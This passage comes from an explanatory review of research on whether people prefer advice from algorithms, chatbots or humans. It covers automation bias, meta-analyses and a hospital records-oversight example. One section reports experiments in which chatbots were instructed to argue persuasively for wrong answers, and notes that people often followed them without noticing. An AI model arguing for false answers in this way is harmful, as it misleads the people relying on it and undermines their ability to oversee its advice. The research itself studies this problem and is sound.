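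Logg and colleagues tested songs and romance to see whether the effect would hold in subjective matters. It did, but participants were predicting other people's tastes rather than consulting their own, and anyone can check a song's chart position a week later. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues cite, people relied on friends more than on recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes, so a person who trusts an algorithm to forecast the charts may still prefer a friend's music recommendations.

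### What researchers expected

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, to predict the results of the matchmaking experiment. The researchers saw the materials, learned how WOA works and how people usually respond to advice, and had a better chance of winning $100 if they predicted well. On average, they expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it 0.12 less. Graduate students and senior researchers were wrong by about the same amount, which suggests that the field had come to believe firmly in algorithm aversion.

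The researchers who had predicted aversion had seen both labels side by side, while each participant had seen only one. Some preferences reverse when people can compare the options directly, so Logg and colleagues added a direct comparison when they repeated the photograph task. Of the 154 participants, 52 chose between seeing advice from another participant and seeing advice from an algorithm, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm.

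However, this choice determined only whose advice participants would see, and they could still ignore it. People might well ask to see an algorithm's estimate out of curiosity and then keep their own.

### Choosing between the algorithm and oneself

For the next experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but only its control condition, in which participants do not see any forecaster perform. Before making any estimate, 403 participants chose which forecast of one state's rank would determine their bonus. Some chose between the model's forecast and another participant's, and the rest chose between the model's and their own.

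Most participants chose the model over human judgment, with 88% choosing it over another participant's judgment and 66% choosing it over their own. The share choosing human judgment almost tripled, from 12% to 34%, when that judgment was their own.

The confidence ratings suggest that the model lost support because participants thought more highly of their own forecasts than of a stranger's (2.86 against 2.53), since they rated the model about equally in the two groups (3.80 and 3.72). Logg and colleagues infer that earlier findings of algorithm aversion may partly reflect people's high opinion of their own judgment. That can't explain the whole effect of seeing errors, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger.

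Confidence doesn't fully explain the choices here either. People choosing between the model and themselves were, on average, much more confident in the model, yet a third of them chose their own judgment. Logg and colleagues mention research in which people follow their intuition even though they recognise that another judgment is more likely to be correct, and something similar may have happened here. If so, asking people which source they consider more accurate would be a poor way to predict which one they will use.

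Participants had also read a flattering description of the model, which called it sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts". This may have raised both percentages, but it can't explain the difference between them, because both groups read it. It probably doesn't fully explain why most people preferred the model to their own judgment either, because Dietvorst and colleagues described their model in much the same way and their control group was almost evenly split. In both experiments, people who hadn't seen the algorithm err didn't shun it, but how strongly people prefer an algorithm to their own judgment remains unclear.

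### Professionals who make forecasts

For their last main experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public, who made forecasts at work less often. Both groups did the photograph task and estimated the probability of three world events. The advice about the events came from a public forecasting tournament and was labelled as coming from either an algorithm or the average forecaster.

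Members of the public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either the algorithm or other forecasters, less than the 30% or so that people typically give. This is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because they discounted other forecasters almost as much. It looks more like egocentric discounting by people who have some reason to trust their own judgment.

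Logg and colleagues report that this reluctance made the professionals less accurate. They measured accuracy on the three events with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is twice the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2. The professionals and the public scored about the same when the advice was labeled as human, but the public scored better than the professionals when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

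The advice itself had mixed success:

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The UK invokes Article 50, the formal step for leaving the EU, before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

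Anyone who adopted the advice on all three events would have averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Members of the public may have gained more on Tesla and Article 50 than they lost on the sanctions. But if the sanctions had come three days later, the advice on that question would have scored 0.03, and ignoring it would have looked much worse. Three events are too few to show how ignoring advice usually affects accuracy. The public's lead in accuracy over the professionals was clearly significant under the algorithm label (p < .001). The evidence that the gap between the groups depended on the label was weaker (p = .042), and the algorithm label did not improve accuracy across the whole sample.

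The evidence that the professionals resisted advice is much stronger than the evidence that resisting it made their forecasts less accurate. Their experience in forecasting may not be why they resisted, however. They were older than the public sample and nearly all men, and Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

The hospital overseer resembles the participants who showed the least algorithm appreciation. Someone who has handled records requests for years is likely to be confident about them, and will compare the model's recommendation with their own view of the case as well as with the rule. A result from members of the public guessing a stranger's weight is weak evidence of how the overseer will decide.

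### What do people hear in the word "algorithm"?

Apart from the tournament forecasters, the human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants. Logg and colleagues defend this as a fair comparison. The advice was an average of participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either people or an algorithm, and its quality was the same under both labels. If the human adviser were a doctor, people might have good reason to expect better advice, and it would be hard to say how much weight that advice deserved.

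The defence is sound, but it limits the conclusion to comparisons between algorithms and peers. Logg and colleagues concede that people may prefer a human expert to a peer, and that this preference may be stronger than their appreciation of algorithms. They cite a 2006 experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined being patients and followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer.

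People may also assume that an algorithm has better evidence. A participant who reads that an algorithm has forecast a song's position could reasonably imagine that it uses sales or streaming figures, which other participants would not have. Giving its forecast more weight would then be sensible, and wouldn't require a preference for algorithms themselves. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, and most described a calculation, a formula or a step-by-step procedure. These answers show that people broadly know what the word means, but they don't show what data people imagine an algorithm using.

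In the first experiment, both labels described the advice as coming from past participants' estimates, so neither source seemed to have extra data. Participants still gave the algorithm's advice 0.15 more weight, perhaps because the phrase "ran calculations" suggested something cleverer than taking an average.

In the song experiment, participants learned that the human advice was the average of 275 people's forecasts. By the reasoning given earlier for 314 people, this average deserves a weight close to 1 if the errors are independent, but participants gave it 0.21. They seem not to have realised how valuable a large average is, so it is unlikely that they trusted "an algorithm" because the word made them think of a large average.

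Logg and colleagues' benchmark experiment, described earlier, supports this. Participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, and they gave its advice a weight of 0.34. In the repeated photograph task, where the label didn't explain how the algorithm worked, the weight was 0.50. The tasks and samples differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But we would expect this difference if people assume that an unexplained algorithm uses something better than other people's guesses, and are less impressed when they learn that it doesn't.

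None of the participants saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues argue that people making real decisions often don't see an algorithm's mistakes either. The outcome of a long-range political or financial forecast may be unknown for years, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Their experiments don't show whether people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes would give its advice less weight than a person's, or still give it more weight but by a smaller margin.

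### Advice from a chatbot

Later experiments have not consistently found appreciation. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) cites some studies that found aversion, some that found appreciation and several that found neither. One recent experiment found a strong preference for AI advice in people's ratings but not in their behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a live text chat instead of advice given as a single number, so their experiment tests a new kind of advice and doesn't replicate the earlier tasks.

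Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Including the human advisers, 572 people took part. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. They told participants truthfully which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they were talking to one. The main results did not change when the researchers excluded those who doubted it.

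People rated the chatbot almost a full standard deviation higher than the human advisers on both rationality and trustworthiness. But they donated an average of £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. When Maier and colleagues compared the two advised groups, the data were about five times as likely if whether the adviser was a chatbot or a person made no difference to donations as if it made one.

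Participants may still have been influenced by the adviser they rated higher. When advisers named a sum, the chatbot suggested £37 on average and people suggested £36, so even someone who trusted the chatbot completely would have had little reason to donate a different amount. A test of which adviser carried more weight would need the two to recommend clearly different sums.

Participants may have rated the chatbot highly because its advice was longer, better argued and more flattering, and they might have rated a human who wrote the same messages just as highly. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65. It also gave more facts, explained its recommendations more often, and affirmed what the participant had done or planned in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Logg and colleagues could rule out differences in the advice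 itself because their participants received the same number regardless of which source it was attributed to.

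## Why do the studies disagree?

Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion, Logg and colleagues found appreciation, and later experiments have found both. Two meta-analyses from 2025 each pool well over a hundred such studies to examine what distinguishes those that found aversion from those that found appreciation. Both cover AI broadly, including robots, and count any preference for a human as aversion, even when the human may be more accurate.

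That is a looser use of the word than Dietvorst and colleagues' original one, and it includes some sensible behaviour. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) note that preferring a human looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm is known to be better, may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which is better, and seems right when people outperform the algorithm.

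### Capability and personalization

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Each effect size is a Cohen's d, here the difference between people's average response to an AI and to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive d means people favoured the AI.

Qin and colleagues propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at a decision and whether the decision calls for personalization, meaning treatment that takes account of someone's individual circumstances. They predict that people will favour AI only when they think it more capable and personalization unnecessary. The pooled results fit this prediction, with d = 0.27 where both conditions held and d = −0.50 everywhere else. If we drew one person's rating of the AI and another person's rating of the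 human at random, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time where both conditions held and 36% of the time elsewhere.

According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Co-author Jackson Lu says they resist it because they want to see themselves as unique and often think AI works by rote. A patient could therefore accept that an AI is better at recognising skin cancer and still want a human doctor.

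The studies covered 93 decision contexts, according to MIT, and Qin and colleagues rated each context on both dimensions. Each rating describes a context as a whole, so the participants in a particular study may have seen the context differently. Qin and colleagues also give results for each combination of high and low ratings, split at the median. The last column below is calculated from their means and standard deviations, assuming true effects follow a bell curve.

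| Rating of the context | Mean d | Range for 80% of new studies | Chance that a new study's true effect points the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capability, low need for personalization | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 | 28% |
| High capability, high need | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 | 18% |
| Low capability, high need | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 | 25% |
| Low capability, low need | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 | 22% |

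As expected, people prefer AI where it seems more capable. The first two rows are more informative. AI seems capable in both, but people favour it only when the task seems impersonal. In the bottom two rows, aversion is weaker where personalization is needed, which is odd if people dislike impersonal treatment. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts only that both figures will be negative, and the difference shrinks to −0.36 against −0.47 when Qin and colleagues remove eight outliers. But the pattern suggests that personalization matters mainly once people think the AI is good enough to consider.

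The overall pattern held when Qin and colleagues dropped the lower-quality studies, but their checks for publication bias were less reassuring. Where personalization seemed necessary, aversion was weaker in published studies than in unpublished ones when AI seemed capable, and stronger when AI seemed less capable.

### A second meta-analysis

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants to measure how consumers respond to AI and how much of their resistance comes from the way researchers study it. The average effect was d = −0.21, a mild preference for humans. But individual effects ran from −2.43 to 1.66, and Zehnle and colleagues estimate that 95% of new studies would have a true effect between −1.20 and 0.78. This range implies that about one in three new studies would find that people prefer the AI.

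Qin and colleagues' average of −0.50 leaves out the contexts in which people favoured AI, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the average of −0.21. The average of all four rows in the table above, weighted by the number of samples in each (52, 23, 38 and 37), is about −0.26. This is cruder than a proper meta-analytic average, but it suggests that the two teams found similar overall results and grouped them differently.

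They do seem to disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues report that appreciation is stronger for robots that people can touch than for intangible algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots, at −0.83, compared with −0.24 for AI described as an algorithm and −0.22 for AI assistants. Only 13 of their 440 effects involved robots, so a few unpopular robots could account for the figure. Both results could also be right, because Qin and colleagues' finding concerns appreciation. Robots could strengthen whatever feeling people already have about AI, whether good or bad.

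Two meta-analyses on the same topic can also differ because researchers make different choices about which studies to include, which of a study's outcomes to count and how to categorize the studies. Most of Zehnle and colleagues' effects come from research in information systems, marketing and management, while Qin and colleagues' collection includes many studies of job applicants, news readers and operators of automated equipment. A customer who dislikes a robot waiter and an applicant who dislikes an automated interview both count as averse to AI, though the two cases may otherwise have little in common.

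Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion has weakened, from an average of −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (0.02), but their feelings about it remained somewhat negative (−0.17). People may have warmed to AI, or researchers may have started studying more popular uses of it. The newest article in Zehnle and colleagues' data is from 2023 and the newest in Qin and colleagues' is from 2022, so neither dataset can cover many people who were used to working with a chatbot.

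### Does it matter how objective the task is?

A common explanation for the mixed results is that people trust algorithms with facts and numbers but not with matters of taste or feeling. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research suggesting that people value AI more, relative to humans, when a task is objective.

The pooled evidence that people favor algorithms more for objective tasks than for subjective ones is weak. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .37). Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate each of the 93 contexts for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion it involved. When they used these ratings in place of capability, personalization or both, no combination predicted appreciation. Among contexts with little need for personalization,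 the more analytical ones averaged −0.20 and the less analytical ones 0.08. This difference could also be chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

How objective a task seems could still affect whether people favour the algorithm. A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many other ways, so it can miss an effect that an experiment could detect by changing only how objective the task seemed. Zehnle and colleagues also had only 69 effects from subjective tasks, compared with 350 from objective ones. However, knowing only that a task is objective isn't enough to predict with much confidence whether people will favour the algorithm. Logg and colleagues' participants gave the algorithm more weight even when the task was as subjective as predicting how much a stranger would enjoy a date.

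### Who the human is

Whether the human alternative is an expert makes a clearer difference. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not (p = .012 for the difference). Four-fifths of their effects involved an expert, whereas the human advisers in Logg and colleagues' studies were mostly other participants. This helps reconcile Logg and colleagues' results with the rest of the literature. It doesn't explain them completely, because an average of 0.01 is indifference, while Logg and colleagues' participants clearly gave the algorithm more weight.

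People also respond to what they learn about performance. The average effect, where a negative number means people favored the human, was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when they were equal and −0.11 when the AI was better. The last figure could be zero, so a better record seems to have removed most or all of the preference for the human without making people prefer the AI.

The dataset doesn't record relative performance for 275 of the 440 effects. If participants in those studies also lacked this information, some may reasonably have assumed that an experienced doctor or judge would do better than an unfamiliar program. Their choices count towards average aversion, but they are quite different from those of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, who had just seen the model outperform them.

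### Stakes

Sunstein and Gaffe discuss what other researchers have called the "tragedy of algorithm aversion". If people resist algorithms most when a decision is grave, such as whether to jail a defendant or how to treat a critically ill patient, and algorithms make those decisions better than people do, then aversion does the most damage when mistakes are most serious.

Zehnle and colleagues found slightly more aversion when the stakes were high (−0.28) than when they were low (−0.17), but the difference could be due to chance (p = .11). Aversion varied more between fields, and not consistently with the stakes. It was strongest in transportation, at −0.80, though that estimate is based on only seven effects. It was −0.45 in law and public safety, −0.40 in social welfare and −0.12 in operations and management. In healthcare, where the stakes are often high, it was −0.19, about the same as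 in entertainment and lifestyle (−0.18). Perhaps people object to algorithms in court for moral reasons that don't apply to reading a medical scan. If so, researchers would learn more by asking people why they object than by comparing stakes.

### Attitudes and behaviour

Studies can also disagree because some record what people think of an adviser and others record what people do. Maier and colleagues' participants rated a chatbot far above human advisers but donated about as much after talking to either. Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour across the literature.

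Zehnle and colleagues' results are less clear. People's feelings about AI (−0.31) were more negative than their beliefs about it (−0.11), so a questionnaire about comfort and one about competence could give quite different impressions of the same system. But studies that measured actual behaviour didn't differ reliably from those that didn't (−0.14 against −0.23). *Not all AI is created equal* reports in its summary that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons in the published analysis give this little support. Effects were slightly smaller when participants had real incentives and slightly larger in field settings, which supplied only 21 of the effects, and either difference could be due to chance.

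Both teams found that results depend on whether the same people assess both the AI and the human. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was twice as strong when they did (−0.38) as when separate groups assessed one each (−0.19). Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation with separate groups. Seeing the two together may make people notice what a human offers that an AI doesn't, or it may simply lead them to pick a side.

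### A bank's customers

Most of these studies compare an AI working alone with a human working alone, but many organisations have a person check the AI's output. The AI's degree of autonomy seems to matter a good deal. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. In 2021, Yang and colleagues tested how adding a person alongside the AI affected real customers of a large German savings bank.

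Researchers trained a neural network on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen. Twenty-seven of a bank's advisers then assessed ten loans each, before and after seeing the AI's risk estimate, and had the final say on whether to recommend investing. Seeing the estimate moved their assessments towards the AI's, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their recommendations were not reliably better or worse than the AI's.

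In the second stage, customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. At least one in ten customers would be paid according to one of their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to advice from the AI alone, advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, or the same banker's advice with no mention of the AI. They analysed 130 customers, 42 to 45 in each group.

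For four of the loans, the AI and the banker gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from both and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, Yang and colleagues estimated the gap at 15.5 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's involvement reassured customers as a cue about the source, rather than as a reason to think the advice more accurate. Customers followed the advice at least as much when they didn't know that an AI had been involved. If they had expected a banker and an AI to catch each other's mistakes, they should have followed it less. The elaboration likelihood model makes the same distinction between cues and reasons, and Dijkstra's findings on expert systems also seemed to fit that model.

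The gap was 21 points for the riskier loans and a statistically uncertain 9 points for the safer ones, which they see as further support. People who feel unsure might well want reassurance more. But both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

In the field experiment, the advice differed on six loans, and customers were told the AI's accuracy, but not the banker's when they believed the banker had worked alone. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in which everyone received the same advice and was told it was right about 70% of the time. Among the 87 participants they analysed, those who thought a banker had been involved followed the advice in 71% of cases, and the others in 65%. After adjustment, the gap was 7 percentage points, about half as large as in the bank but statistically significant.

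Before learning who would advise them, these participants had guessed how accurate each kind of adviser was. They put the AI close to 70% and a banker working alone significantly lower, so they don't seem to have followed the banker because they thought bankers were more accurate. Those who had felt unsure about their own decisions reported more emotional trust when a banker was involved, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more. But participants answered the trust questions after making their decisions, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed the advice.

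Customers in the bank gained from listening to the banker, because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues warn that people would also follow bad advice more readily. An organisation could use a human signature to win acceptance for its AI even if the person signing improved nothing. In the hospital, a patient may object less to the release of a record if told that a member of staff approved it rather than that the system released it, even if the staff member barely looked at the request.

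### Different people, different reasons

Averages also hide disagreement between people. Sunstein and Gaffe reviewed the literature for reasons why someone might reject an algorithm, and their list includes:

- a wish to make one's own choices
- a moral or emotional objection to letting an algorithm decide
- a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm can't
- not understanding why algorithms perform well
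- forgiving human errors more readily than algorithmic ones.

People's feelings about choosing can lead to either aversion or appreciation. A person who enjoys planning a holiday may not want an algorithm to do it, however good the result, while someone who finds managing a pension stressful may be glad to hand it over. Sunstein and Gaffe speculate that this dislike of choosing produces some algorithm appreciation. The wish to choose for oneself is irrelevant in an experiment that compares the algorithm with a stranger, which is another reason the results depend on the comparison used.

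The reasons for aversion also call for different responses. Accuracy figures should persuade someone who didn't know the algorithm performs well, but they may do little for an experienced cardiologist who would have to accept that a program can match skills built up over twenty years. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that strong evidence of better outcomes might also soften moral objections and the wish for control, but they call the supporting data preliminary.

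In surveys by Sunstein and Lucia Reisch, people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm split roughly evenly, and sizeable groups kept their preference whatever they then learned about the two. When an experiment finds no preference on average, its participants may therefore be divided rather than indifferent. Two experiments with the same materials could also disagree because one happened to recruit more people from one of these groups.

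### Predicting a new case

Qin and colleagues' account comes closest of these to a rule for predicting what people will do in a situation nobody has studied. Lu told MIT that capability and personalization explain much of people's preferences. But even where the ratings favour AI on both counts, the table above implies that more than a quarter of new studies would have a true effect in the opposite direction.

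A more basic difficulty is that both ratings are judgments, and people can reasonably disagree about them. In Logg and colleagues' matchmaking experiment, one person might call the task highly personal because attraction depends on the individual. Another might say that participants were forecasting a stranger's opinion, so they didn't need advice tailored to themselves. The first person would predict aversion. The second would predict appreciation if they also thought an algorithm better at the task. Logg and colleagues found appreciation, but if we choose the rating after seeing the result, we can make it fit either outcome, and the experiment no longer tests the theory.

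Ratings of a context also can't explain why people in the same context behave differently. All the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' airline experiment had the same task, and those who had seen the model err chose it less often. The theory could account for this if errors lower perceived capability, but then researchers would have to measure each person's view of the algorithm at the time. A fair test would ask people for both judgments before they reveal any preference, then check whether those judgments predict their choices better than their belief about which adviser is more accurate.

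People's views of what AI can do may also change quickly. The idea that AI can't take account of individual circumstances made more sense when AI meant a formula with five inputs than it does for a chatbot that can ask about them. Maier and colleagues' participants discussed a fairly personal decision with a chatbot and rated the chatbot more trustworthy than a human adviser. If people stop seeing AI as impersonal, they may no longer trust it less for decisions that call for personalized advice.

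In the hospital, the overseer might think the model is good at recognising emergencies but this patient's situation is unusual enough to need individual attention. On Qin and colleagues' account, the overseer would then prefer human judgment to the model's. A colleague who has the same opinion of the model but regards the request as routine could follow it. Neither prediction covers the records rule, because both meta-analyses compare AI with people. A rule that forbids every release to a third party is even less tailored to the individual patient than the model's advice, so an overseer who rejects the model as too impersonal would have at least as much reason to object to the rule.

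## Do people notice when an algorithm's advice is wrong?

Most of the experiments so far measured how much weight people give an algorithm overall. It also matters whether they give more weight to its good advice than to its bad. Someone who trusts an algorithm in general can still use it well if they notice when it is wrong. Psychologists studied this in simulated cockpits long before chatbots existed.

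### Errors in the cockpit

Engineers add computer monitors and decision aids to cockpits, intensive care units and nuclear power plants to reduce human error. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether such an aid reduces error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers using a basic flight simulator. Half relied on the flight instruments alone, while the other half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better.

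People using an aid like this can make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert. If a gauge shows a fault and the computer gives no warning, a student who has stopped watching the gauges will miss the fault. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance. For example, the computer recommends shutting down an engine that the gauges show is healthy, and the student shuts it down.

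Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to falsely remember cues they had expected to see. An overseer could make the same mistake when honestly reporting what they checked.

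More reliable automation can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate aid can still be safer, because it makes fewer errors to catch. If an aid errs in 10 cases out of 100 and people catch half of the errors, five get through, whereas an aid that errs only once lets through one error at most, even if nobody notices it.

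In the hospital, the overseer sees the paramedic's request because the system detected a conflict and passed the case on. That protects against an error of omission, but the overseer could still commit an error of commission by following the model's bad advice and releasing the record. Errors of omission would happen in cases the system handles alone, where it may release a record without detecting a conflict.

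### Chatbots that were always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which some advisers gave wrong answers every time. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, every adviser was a large language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

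The first four conversations established the chatbot's track record. They covered two questions the participant had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently got wrong. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the correct answer all four times, twice or never. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows the share who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

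| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: a question they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: a question they had confidently got right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

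The three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all students. About half of those in the third received one-line hints instead of conversations. The researchers randomly decided who got feedback in the third experiment, so the difference between its two rows is the best evidence of the effect of feedback.

With feedback, people relied much more on the chatbot that had been right. Without it, they were about as likely to follow a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times. The difference between 48% and 38% in the last row could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

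In the third experiment, however, the chatbot's final answer was always wrong, so the 67% of participants with a helpful chatbot and feedback who switched to it gave up a correct answer. Participants had been 95% sure of their own answer on average. Switching was understandable, because they had just learned that two of the four answers they felt surest about were wrong, while the chatbot had been right about all four. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants could learn from the feedback that the chatbot was usually right, but not that its final answer was an exception.

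In the first experiment, 61% of participants switched their answer, which is harder to defend. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite of its advice. Participants could have done this by keeping their original answer. They were very unsure about this question, and Jones and colleagues estimated from their stated confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance, but 61% is still significantly more.

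These participants had already become more sceptical of the always-wrong chatbot. When it disagreed with them on questions they felt sure about, the share who adopted its answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The share rose again on the fifth question, where they were unsure. Knowing that an adviser is bad may do little to protect people who have no firm view of their own.

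Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up through good advice. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people turn away from a model after seeing it err. But participants in that research could see the true results. People who never learn the correct answer can keep trusting an algorithm that makes the same errors.

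### What people notice without feedback

Participants without feedback noticed some false advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But in the final conversation, those who had resisted false answers trusted the always-wrong chatbot as much as others trusted the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

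In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. People who oversee a system in a hospital could therefore give fairly sensible answers when asked how reliable it is, and still follow its bad advice.

People noticed false answers mainly when they already felt sure of the right one. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a true answer was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one when participants had been 50% confident in their own answer, but 17 points more persuasive when they had been 90% confident. This is discouraging because people usually ask for advice when they are unsure. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the chatbot, but those who said they enjoy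 effortful thinking were slightly better.

Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, without the chatbot's arguments. In the early rounds without feedback, when the hint disagreed with them, they adopted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones, so they couldn't tell them apart. Participants who could discuss the answer with the chatbot distinguished true from false much better, but they also adopted more of the false answers (48%). A learned model's explanations could likewise help an overseer find a flaw in its recommendation, but also make a flawed recommendation more convincing.

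Even participants who got feedback couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, the always-wrong chatbot had been deliberately instructed to mislead, but those who used it rated this explanation about as likely as accidental errors (5.9 and 5.7 out of 7).

The experiments did not pay participants for correct answers, and each lasted only five short conversations. People with more to lose might check more carefully. The chatbots also argued for false answers on purpose, and Jones and colleagues point out that a system might argue more persuasively if it could choose its own position or had made an honest mistake.

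### Chatbots compared with human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a chatbot with human advisers. Its 263 decision-makers were recruited online, and all got feedback. The human advisers were other participants, whom the researchers also instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, decision-makers ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%.

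The chatbot and the human advisers gave different advice, so this is not algorithm appreciation as Logg and colleagues measured it. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. The human advisers were unfamiliar with the subject, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had first given. The researchers also described both kinds of adviser only as "an advisor". About half of the people who talked to a human thought it was an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the rest. The chatbot's arguments probably mattered more than its identity.

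A good track record made people more likely to follow advice only when it came from the chatbot. On the final question, people followed the chatbot 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, or that human advisers explained even correct answers too badly to get much credit for them.

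People also seemed better at noticing when a human was wrong. Human advisers persuaded them 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for the chatbot. The difference between true and false answers was clearly significant for human advisers and borderline for the chatbot, but the data can't establish that it was larger for human advisers.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

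Kahn and colleagues measured both errors in the same task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received an identification from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did not know that the advice was right only half the time.

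These are the results for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide:

| Share of all counted trials | Public (1,592 trials) | Cadets (516 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Because only about half of the advice was wrong, these figures imply that the public followed about 18% of the wrong advice and the cadets about 8%.

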